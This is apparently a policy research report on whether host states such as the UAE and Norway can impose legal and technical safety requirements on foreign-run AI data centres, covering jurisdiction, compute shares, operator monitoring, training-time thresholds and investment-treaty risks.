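# Host-state jurisdiction over foreign-run AI data centres as a lever for an international AI agreement

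## Who has legal authority over a data centre abroad, and how much computing is there

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Most of the largest are in the United States. Several big projects elsewhere use another country's land and electricity but have American chips and an American customer, which leaves room for argument about whose law governs the computing. The country where a data centre stands is its host state, and the country where the company that operates or rents it is headquartered is the home state.

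Suppose an American developer wants to train its next model on machines in Abu Dhabi, which its engineers will operate remotely from California. The government of the United Arab Emirates asks for a safety check first, and the developer answers that it already follows American law. Whether the Emirati government can insist depends partly on international law, which is fairly clear, and partly on who holds which piece of the project. How much the answer matters depends on how much of the world's compute, the processing capacity behind AI, is in countries that might ask for such checks, and on whether frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable models of the day, happens there. Much of the world's AI hardware is used instead for inference, which means running finished models to answer requests.

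### The layers of a project

A foreign-run AI data centre normally has several owners, so the usual label, "foreign-owned", is too coarse to settle who has legal authority over it. One party holds the land and the power supply, and another may put up the building and buy the chips. An operator runs the machines or sells access to them. A tenant rents the capacity and may use it to serve another company that develops the model. Stargate UAE, a project for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and a campus near Narvik in northern Norway divide these roles differently.

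| Layer | Stargate UAE | Narvik |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Site within a 10-square-mile campus in the emirate of Abu Dhabi | Site outside Narvik, on local hydropower |
| Building | G42 (Emirati) | Nscale (British) |
| Chips | G42, likely | Nscale, likely |
| Operator | G42 with several American companies | Nscale |
| Tenant | OpenAI (American) | Microsoft (American), likely |
| Model developer | OpenAI | OpenAI, as a customer of Microsoft |

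The Abu Dhabi entries for chips and tenant come from *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page in the data centre directory that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI thinks G42, an Emirati technology group, probably owns the chips. It also notes reported export agreements under which G42, the American cloud company Oracle or both could buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The best evidence on the building and its operation is a US Commerce Department announcement of May 2025, which Epoch AI quotes in a separate database. According to the announcement, G42 builds the wider campus and several American companies help to operate it.

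Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, owns the data centre at Narvik, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* The trade directory Baxtel records an earlier plan that gave half of the site to the Norwegian industrial group Aker. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* lists Nscale as the likely owner of the chips and Microsoft as their likely user. Microsoft took capacity first meant for OpenAI, but OpenAI is still involved. *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nscale is building the complex for Microsoft and its customer, OpenAI.

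An American company probably owns neither the building nor the chips at either the Abu Dhabi or the Norwegian site. The chip design and the customer are American, as is part of the operation in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government can therefore give its orders to G42, an Emirati company, without involving a foreign owner. Norway would have to deal with an American tenant and a British operator, over which the British government could also claim authority.

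### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers separate the power to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from the power to enforce them. A state can pass a law about conduct in another country and still have no lawful way to send an inspector there.

Lawyers recognise several grounds on which a state may make rules. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains who can claim authority over a data centre using the standard American summary of these grounds, the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, which is published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct within its borders and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there, though lawyers often treat authority based on effects as a separate "effects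 principle". Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. More than one state can therefore have a valid claim to regulate the same training run.

The classic statement of the limit on enforcement comes from a case about a collision on the high seas between the French mail steamer Lotus and the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on 2 August 1926. The Boz-Kourt sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule forbade it.

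The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. It held first and most firmly that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it. Inside its own borders, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and its courts to persons, property and acts elsewhere. The judges added that Turkey could also rely on where the effects of the offence fell, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which they treated like Turkish territory. The *Restatement* limits rule-making more strictly than the court did. It requires a genuine connection between a state and what it regulates, which a host state easily has with machines on its soil.

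The Emirati government may therefore both regulate the developer in Abu Dhabi and enforce its rules there. It can send officials to the site, order the operator to refuse the training run, or cut the power. The United States may regulate the same run because the developer is American, and it can fine the company or prosecute its executives at home, but its officers may not enter the data centre without Emirati consent. A third country that expects harm from the finished model could invoke the effects principle, but it could do little to enforce its rules unless the developer had staff, assets or customers there.

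The host state's advantage is its physical control over the data centre. But the engineers, the company's records and most of its money may be out of reach, and the host then has to work through the machines, the local operator and access to the site. The home state lacks physical control over the machines, but it can get round much of this problem by ordering people within its own borders to act on them remotely.

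The US CLOUD Act of 2018 (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) works this way. It obliges American service providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, wherever the data are stored. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a running data centre where both countries could claim authority. The site is at Øvrebø in southern Norway, and its chips belong to CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Norway has territorial authority over the building and everything in it, but American investigators could serve a demand on CoreWeave in the United States for data stored there, without sending anyone to Norway. If Norwegian law forbade the transfer, the company could not comply with both countries' legal requirements. Richardson and colleagues note that China has also passed laws requiring its companies to answer government requests for data regardless of where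 they store it.

The CLOUD Act covers access to data and gives nobody the power to stop a training run, so it does not prove that the United States already controls computation abroad. It does show that a legislature can impose a duty on a company that applies wherever the company's machines are. The *Lotus* judgment does not establish whether such a duty or the host state's law takes precedence. Richardson and colleagues argue that whether a legal claim leads to actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments. They expect the United States to have to negotiate its claims with host states, as it did over data after the CLOUD Act.

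### Whose companies run the data centres

How far a home state's authority extends abroad depends on who operates the data centres there. Richardson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to count these data centres. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, and searched by hand where it returned nothing clear. They took no data from the tool's summaries and reviewed every entry themselves. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with a combined investment of $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Because few projects disclose their chips, they used investment value as a stand-in for compute.

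| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (in China and abroad) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one project in five, but those projects make up 48% of the total value. This share is uncertain mainly because more than a third of the value, shown in the last row of the table, has no identified operator, perhaps because planned projects often have not named one yet. The American share could be anywhere from 48%, if local companies run all of those projects, to 84%, if American companies do. Richardson and colleagues put it at about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator. They also write that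 foreign companies operate roughly 53% of the total, but this figure seems to count all Chinese operators, including those in China. Their table attributes only 1% of the value to Chinese companies outside China, so the foreign share is nearer 49%.

Companies can also be involved in a data centre without operating it. American companies had some role, as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier, in 93% of AI projects by value, and every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs. Narvik would be hard to classify by their method. The site is British because Nscale runs the machines, but it could count as American because Microsoft rents them and uses them to serve a customer. A count by operator alone may miss an American company that rents from the operator. Norway and Saudi Arabia are two of only five countries in the data with both American and Chinese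 operators.

Investment value is an imperfect measure of compute because, as the researchers acknowledge in general terms, costs do not rise in proportion to compute. Estimates in Epoch AI's directory show how large the error can be. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* gives a capital cost of $17.9 billion for 584,000 H100-equivalents on a campus in the Malaysian state of Johor. An H100-equivalent is a unit that expresses compute as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The figures for Narvik, in Norway, are $3.5 billion and 265,000. The cost per unit is therefore about $31,000 in Johor and $13,000 in Narvik, so a dollar of investment represents more than twice as much compute in Narvik. Investment value also does not show whether a company uses the machines to train a frontier model, answer users' requests or store bank records.

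The data are also old. Richardson and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE. Some plans also fail, and 12% of projects in the dataset had reported a serious setback such as a delay or cancellation. In Malaysia the share was 30%.

The researchers use their results to estimate how much of the world's data centre capacity American law reaches. They start with the 54% that Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, places in the United States, and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The total is 76%, or 80% using the share for AI projects. "Reach" here means a legal ground on which to make a claim, and most of these claims are untested. The 54% also describes large cloud data centres in general, whereas AI compute is more concentrated.

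### How much AI compute stands abroad

The most recent count by location, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records. According to that count, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and about 18% is in all other countries combined. If American companies operate 56% of the compute in those other countries, the share that Richardson and colleagues found for AI projects, then the United States has a territorial or nationality-based claim to jurisdiction over roughly 82% of the world's AI compute. This figure is only a rough guide because it combines two datasets with different dates and units.

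Earlier estimates were similar. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had most of the world's AI supercomputer performance, with China second, and that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. Epoch AI's figures for May 2025 put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15%. The fall from 15% to 10% need not mean that China lost ground, because one count adds up known clusters and the other tracks shipments. Both counts are unreliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds, and customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025.

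Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Host states have territorial authority over the part of that hardware that is abroad, but no foreign government has enforcement power over the rest, which is in the United States.

To give a better sense of what host states have today, the table lists individual AI data centres outside the United States and China by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The Melbourne figures come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's dataset of September 2026; the others come from the directory itself.

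| Site | Running | Planned | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW, 584,000 H100-equivalents | No further growth projected | Unknown | None listed |
| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW, 51,000 | None listed | CoreWeave | OpenAI (speculative) |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | 41 MW, 46,000 | No further growth projected | Firmus | None listed |
| Stargate UAE | 0 | 200 MW, 253,000 by December 2026; 1,000 MW, 2,021,000 by early 2028 | G42 (likely) | OpenAI |
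| Microsoft Narvik, Norway | 0 | 92 MW, 265,000 by the end of 2026 | Nscale (likely) | Microsoft (likely) |

Only the Malaysian campus is large by world standards, and half of its running capacity is estimated from construction progress. Six buildings with 240 MW looked complete in January 2026. Epoch AI counts the other four as running from October because they looked nearly finished in April and would need about six more months. DayOne has a second campus at Kempas, also in Johor.

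The projection for Stargate UAE is uncertain, despite its precise numbers. The latest satellite image behind it dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete and Epoch AI saw no clear evidence of work on any others. The opening date for those two relies on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which itself ran more than a year late. The full Narvik campus is to draw 230 MW, but the table covers only the part due this year. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft's order of more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips will follow in 2027.

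These numbers are small next to those of the largest American sites. Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in Memphis, ran at 1,246 MW in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than twice the total now running across the whole table. Nusajaya ranked fifth in the world in a slightly earlier edition of Epoch AI's overview, but Meta's Prometheus site has since taken that place. Stargate UAE would, when complete, hold more compute than Colossus 2 does now, but by then the largest American sites will also have grown. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are all in the United States and range from 1,531 to 2,263 MW, with completion in 2027 or 2028. About one in five of the ranking's individual estimates differs from the true power by more than a factor of 1.4.

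Announced capacity far exceeds what is being built. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale plans in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, more than the 15.7 GW of IT power at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory. The forecast treats the largest of these projects as more likely to fail than projects in the United States or Europe, and it assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold about 11% of world compute by the end of the decade. Some of the plans consist of little more than a power figure and a date. Epoch AI calls its completion year for the second phase of a 1,500 MW campus at Neom, in Saudi Arabia, a very rough guess.

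There is even less evidence about frontier training. The directory's entries for these five sites list a chip owner for four and a user for three, though two of those users are only likely or possible. The entries do not identify the work being done. A large site may serve many customers at once, so it does not necessarily host a single large training run. An AI developer's name on a lease would be weak evidence of training, because developers also need chips for inference. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so the presence of chips in a host country does not show that a frontier developer uses them. Epoch AI also says that frontier developers mostly do not own the chips they use, so a host state could not learn from ownership records who was training what on its territory.

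## What a host state could require, and what it could see

A host state could pass laws requiring companies to tell it who is training a model on its territory, and could impose other duties on the same sites. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) explains why even a small country might be able to enforce such requirements.

### Why location gives small states some power

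A developer can send a model's code and training data across a border over the internet, but the chips have to be housed somewhere, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A country with such data centres could set conditions on training there even if it is neither home to the developers, as the United States is, nor an important market for them, as the European Union is. It could, for example, refuse to let training begin until an auditor had certified the algorithms and data sets. If enough developers needed its data centres, its rules would affect which systems reached the world market.

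The weakness of this argument is that a host state controls the machines but not the developer, who may be able to rent others elsewhere. The researchers' interviews with ten experts suggest that developers could usually send training work to American data centres without much loss of performance. Voice assistants and similar services respond too slowly if the machines are far from the user, so companies tend to run inference closer to their customers. A host therefore has less leverage over training than over inference, unless chips and power are scarce elsewhere or other hosts impose the same rule.

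Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the cloud regions of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023 to find out which countries could use this power. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres that customers can choose by location. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, offered Nvidia chips relevant to AI. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22. These two countries and 15 others offered the A100 or H100, the chips best suited to training at the time. Another 13 countries had only the older V100, which was more useful for inference. The researchers called the two groups the "Compute North" and the "Compute South", and the remaining countries the "Compute Desert".

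Norway and the UAE were in the Compute Desert in 2023 because none of their cloud regions offered the relevant chips. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia each had one region with V100s. These results are now mostly out of date, as the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia shows. The census recorded which types of chip a region offered but not how many, and it left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. A census of public cloud regions might also miss a site built for a single tenant, such as Stargate UAE.

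In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) extended their earlier census to nine providers and also examined ownership and chip supply. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies, and most of the chips came from Nvidia. A host that relies on foreign companies both to run its data centres and to supply replacement chips has more to lose if they leave.

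### From the building permit to the power supply

A host state could apply its rules in stages, from the building permit to an order to stop a training run. Different companies would have to comply at different stages, and most stages would probably need new legislation.

| Measure | Who must comply | Law the host needs |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in a building permit, grid connection or operating licence | Owner of the building, then the operator | Planning or energy law that allows such conditions, or a new licensing law |
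| Registration | Operator | A statute or regulation that says which sites are large enough |
| Identification of large customers | Operator, and any cloud company that resells capacity | A statute compatible with privacy law |
| Notice before a large training run | Developer, with a check by the operator | A statute that sets a training threshold |
| Safety check or outside evaluation | Developer | A statute that sets the standard and appoints a body to apply it |
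| Inspection | Owner and operator | Powers of entry, with rules on confidentiality |
| Suspension of the run or of power | Operator or grid company | Power to give orders, with stated grounds and a right of appeal |

A host has the most bargaining power before construction, when the investor still needs land and a grid connection. But in many legal systems, an authority may attach conditions to a permit only for the purposes of the law that authorises the permit. A planning office that can regulate noise and water use may have no authority over training runs. A separate operating licence would avoid this problem, because the legislature could make AI safety one of the licence's purposes. A government can also renew or amend an operating licence, whereas a building permit gives it little influence once the building is finished. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024)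 suggests that governments could license companies that provide computing capacity, including developers that supply their own, as they license operators of critical infrastructure.

Registration would show the host which sites exist and how large they are. Norway already requires it, and the European Union collects energy data from data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second if they also had fast internal networks. Public information is a poor substitute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although its search covered only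 large sites. A host could also check its register against the grid company's records.

Customer identification should be manageable because few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues recommend checks like those banks make on high-risk clients, which can include investigating who ultimately owns a company. Identifying customers is harder when one rents through another. If Nscale had to identify only its direct customer at Narvik, it would probably name Microsoft and leave out OpenAI. The law would have to require Microsoft to identify its own large customers.

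A foreign developer might have no office, staff or bank account in the host country, so a fine for failing to give notice of a training run could be hard to collect. The host could instead forbid the local data centre operator to supply compute above the training threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which the operator enforces the developer's duty.

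Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include government approval before training. A safety check at that stage cannot test the model, because it does not yet exist. Reviewers can examine the training plan, the data, the security of the site and test results from the developer's earlier models. To test the new model's abilities, they would need access to partly trained versions during the run or to the finished model afterwards. The audit that Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest covers the algorithms and data, so the host would need further powers to require tests of the model itself. A small government might also have to hire outside evaluators, since few people can do this work.

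Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. Inspectors can count chips, compare the total with the register, read the operator's logs and install meters, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. They would also see commercially sensitive equipment, so an operator would probably demand strict confidentiality rules before accepting regular visits.

Stopping a customer's work is technically simple. Operators already cut off accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. An operator could also reduce the customer's capacity while officials investigated, but it could not target one model without seeing the customer's code or data. The operator would need a legal order or a contract term to protect it from a claim for breach of contract. The 2023 executive order contained no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model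 that might later be misused.

If the operator refused to act, the host could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at a known site, but it would also stop the work of every other customer there. A developer that had already copied a partly trained model to another country could continue training it there. To prevent this, the host would need rules on moving the model as well as on using the machines.

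Nearly all of these measures depend on the operator's honesty, and the operator earns its money from the tenant. Heim and colleagues think the risk of false reports is greatest where the developer runs its own data centre or has close financial ties to the company that does. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and, in some cases, direct inspection. A host could reduce the risk by making the operator's licence depend on accurate reports.

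### What an operator can observe

Operators already collect much of the information a host would want, because they need it to bill customers and keep the machines working. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found in providers' privacy policies, other public information and interviews.

| Information | What it can show | Does the operator have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
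| Names, addresses, payment details | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
| Number of chips and hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training, and roughly how much there is | Yes | Partly, probably with some loss of performance |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | The same, in more detail | Sometimes | Partly, probably with some loss of performance |
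| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and how the customer trains it | No | Not applicable |

An operator can use these records to classify a workload, or work out what type of task the machines are doing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Researchers had already trained software that used data on chip activity to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But they had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake led to a false report to a regulator.

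The signs of training also change with the methods used. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, generates a lot of output during training, and from outside, that part could look much like inference. A large tenant may also rent "bare metal" machines, on which it controls all the software. The operator would then see less of what happened inside each machine, though it would still control the network.

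The host state would not see what the model learns or what the developer wants it for. A run that produced a model for finding software vulnerabilities could have the same power and billing records as one that produced a customer-service model. Operators normally promise not to look at customers' code or data, and customers can encrypt their data. "Confidential computing" is a promising way round this. It uses protected areas inside modern chips to prove one fact about a workload without revealing the rest. For example, a developer might prove that it had run a required safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

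More recent research has looked for checks that do not rely on the operator's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes devices that record random samples of the data passing between servers. These should be easier to install than taps on the connections between individual chips, but they may reveal less. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, distinguished undeclared training from declared work by measuring a chip's electrical current from outside. However, he tested only one chip with a small model, and he needed honest recordings of the permitted work.

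*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a low rating to the number of chips in a workload as evidence of training. Under an agreement between states, a single customer could control a whole site and split one large job into many that looked harmless. A company that rented an entire campus could do the same. Inspectors would need evidence of how data moved between the supposedly separate jobs.

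Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could control known sites even if the compute needed for a dangerous model fell, because inspectors could always shut the sites down as a last resort. They expect enforcement to fail first at hidden sites. Their study covers only technical feasibility, not whether a host would have the legal power or political will to use these measures.

### How much time a host would have

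An operator can estimate the upper limit of a customer's compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use. The first phase of Stargate UAE shows how quickly a large site could reach a training threshold. Epoch AI expects about 253,000 H100-equivalents there. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed in practice, the whole first phase would perform:

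253,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁰ operations a second

A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take a million seconds, or about 12 days. The table gives the times for other thresholds and for different parts of the campus. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and the 2023 American order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

| Capacity used for one run | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
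|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the first phase | 4.6 days | 46 days | 231 days |
| The whole first phase | 28 hours | 12 days | 58 days |
| The whole first phase, at 8-bit precision | 14 hours | 6 days | 29 days |
| The full campus planned for 2028 | 3.4 hours | 34 hours | 7 days |

The 8-bit figures assume that the chips work twice as fast at the lower precision and achieve the same 40% of their maximum speed. All the figures assume that the developer uses the available chips for a single run without interruption, so they are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

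Monthly reports would be too late for a host that wanted to stop a run of 10²⁶ operations, because the developer could finish it between two reports. The duty to report would have to apply before the run began and depend on how much compute the developer planned to use. As a second check, the operator could alert the government when a run passed 10²⁵ operations. If the run used only the first phase of the campus, the alert would come about ten days before it reached 10²⁶. If it used the full campus, the alert would come about 31 hours before, which is hardly enough time for officials to hear the developer's case and issue a lawful order.

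A long notice period would give developers a good reason to train elsewhere. If a developer had to wait 30 days before a 12-day run, the process would take 42 days. The host could shorten the delay by reviewing the developer's safety procedures and the site's security in advance. It would then need only a few days to check the details of each new run. The host could reserve the full review for developers new to the country or for runs much larger than any the developer had done before.

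The host could not identify a training run from total compute alone. A tenant using the whole first phase would perform 10²⁶ operations every 12 days, even if it only answered users' requests. To learn how the tenant divided this total between training and other work, the host would have to combine the tenant's declarations with the operator's evidence about the type of workload.

A developer might also stop just below the threshold and continue with another operator, perhaps in another country. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that operators record both how fast a customer uses compute and how much it uses in total. A customer using 10²⁰ operations a second is clearly capable of a frontier run even if its total at one site is still small.

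A host concerned only with the largest runs could ignore many small data centres, at least until developers can train equally capable models with much less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under the same assumptions as before, a 10 MW site would need about 29 days for 10²⁵ operations and more than nine months for 10²⁶.

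### Contracts and investment treaties

A host with the power to pass a safety law may still have to pay foreign companies for its effects. It may have signed a contract with a stabilisation clause, a promise to protect an investor from later changes in the law. Some of these clauses freeze the law for a project as it stood on the date of signature. Others allow the law to change but require the government to compensate the investor for the extra cost. Stabilisation clauses are common in contracts for oil, mining and power projects, where investors spend large sums before they earn anything, and a data centre investor has similar reasons to ask for one.

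Arbitrators do not always read such clauses broadly. Kuwait ended the concession of the American oil company Aminoil in 1977, although it had promised not to do so by legislation. In 1982 a tribunal held that such a general promise did not prevent Kuwait from nationalising the concession, though Kuwait had to pay compensation. A new notice requirement would interfere with a project much less than nationalisation, but an explicit clause about regulatory costs could still make the requirement expensive for the host state.

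A freezing clause preserves safety duties that are already in the law or the licence when the investor signs. If the government adds them later, the investor can argue that they breach the contract. A host could avoid this argument by excluding safety laws from the clause. The main contracts for Stargate UAE and Narvik do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether either project has such a clause.

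Investment treaties can protect a company even without a special contract. Each government promises to treat investors from the other country fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Many treaties let an investor take a claim directly to international arbitrators. Companies have used this right to challenge public health and environmental rules. One such case, *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, decided in July 2016, is a good guide to how a tribunal might treat an AI safety rule.

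Uruguay had increased health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of cigarette packets. It had also limited each brand to one version, because smokers might believe that versions in lighter colours were less harmful. Philip Morris stopped selling seven of its thirteen varieties there. It argued that Uruguay had in effect taken its trademarks and treated it unfairly, and asked for about $22 million.

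The tribunal rejected all the claims. It held that a state need not pay compensation for a public health measure that is taken in good faith, non-discriminatory and proportionate to its purpose. It also held that a company cannot expect the law to stay the same unless the state has made it a specific promise. One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, dissented in part because he thought too little evidence supported the rule allowing only one version per brand.

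An AI safety rule would have a good chance of surviving a similar claim if it applied to every site above a given size, including those run by local companies. It would be less likely to survive if the threshold covered only one American tenant, or if officials suspended a training run without giving reasons. The host would also need good evidence of the danger. Uruguay could cite decades of research on smoking and the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, whereas governments still disagree about the risks of training AI models. Later tribunals also don't have to follow the Uruguay decision.

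The United States appears to have no bilateral investment treaty in force with the UAE, Norway, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia. Its 1928 treaty of friendship and commerce with Norway does not allow companies to take Norway to arbitration. The trade agreement that Britain and Norway signed in 2021 does not allow this either, which limits what Nscale could do as a British company. An American company investing directly in any of the four countries would therefore depend mainly on its contract, local courts and help from its own government.

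A foreign company might gain treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in a third country. Philip Morris, an American group, used Swiss companies to bring a claim against Uruguay under Switzerland's treaty with that country. Switzerland also has investment treaties with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. Britain has treaties with the UAE and Malaysia, and Malaysia belongs to regional agreements that protect Singaporean investors. The company would have to arrange this before a dispute was likely. In 2015 a tribunal refused to hear a Philip Morris claim against Australia because the group had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when it could already foresee the dispute.

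A tenant would also have to show that it had made an investment. A long lease and spending on equipment might qualify, but an ordinary contract to buy cloud services might not. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first phase in Abu Dhabi at $7.6 billion, hundreds of times what Philip Morris claimed from Uruguay. But investment treaties may not protect most of that sum, because G42 owns the building and probably the chips, and an Emirati company cannot normally use such a treaty against its own government.

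## The United Arab Emirates: the Stargate campus and American licence conditions

The Emirati government should be able to direct G42, the group building Stargate UAE, easily. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. But G42 can get advanced chips only with American permission, and American companies are to help run the machines. To put a safety condition on training, the UAE would have to get American consent or risk its chip supply.

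### What G42 has built so far

President Donald Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5 GW data centre campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the first part of the campus, a 1 GW cluster with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The first 200 MW were to open in 2026. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse the campus with the cluster. In late October 2026, the rest of the campus was still only planned.

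Sources also disagree about which part of the project the cost estimates cover. Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, said in January 2026 that the project would cost more than $30 billion, about 50% more than the first forecasts. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, applies this figure to the whole 5 GW campus, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the 1 GW cluster. Reuters is probably right, because Epoch AI puts the cost of the cluster alone at $37.9 billion.

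The first 200 MW were probably not running by mid-November 2026. In February the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the building structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). In May the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in a speech that the 200 MW would open "very soon" and that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026), though those chips may have gone to other Emirati sites. A promotional feature in June gave the third quarter as the expected completion date (Khaleej Times, *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet*, 2026).

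No opening appears to have taken place by the end of that quarter. In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far construction had progressed, and on 18 November Epoch AI still listed no running capacity. The UAE Embassy promises 500 MW in 2026 on its project page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, but OpenAI and Reuters both give 200 MW.

The companies and governments involved mostly describe using the site for inference. The US Commerce Department expects American cloud companies to use the campus to offer services with short delays to nearly half of the world's population, who live within 3,200 km of the UAE. OpenAI gives almost the same radius for Stargate UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Brookings' *The national security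 implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that distance from users matters for these uses but much less for training.

OpenAI has not ruled out training in Abu Dhabi. It describes Stargate as a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", and the campus's first 200 MW could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. But an Emirati rule on frontier training would at first cover work that nobody has publicly announced plans to do there. This would help the government, because OpenAI would have less reason to fight a rule that disrupted none of its current plans.

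### The bargain of May 2025

The fullest official account of the deal is the US Commerce Department's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), issued on the day of the ceremony. According to its main text, G42 and several American companies would operate the campus together, but Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in the release that American companies would operate the data centres and manage the cloud services.

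If G42, an Emirati company, shares control of the machines, the UAE government can tell it to refuse a training run. If an American company has sole control, the government must either give the order to that company, which may ask Washington for help, or cut the power.

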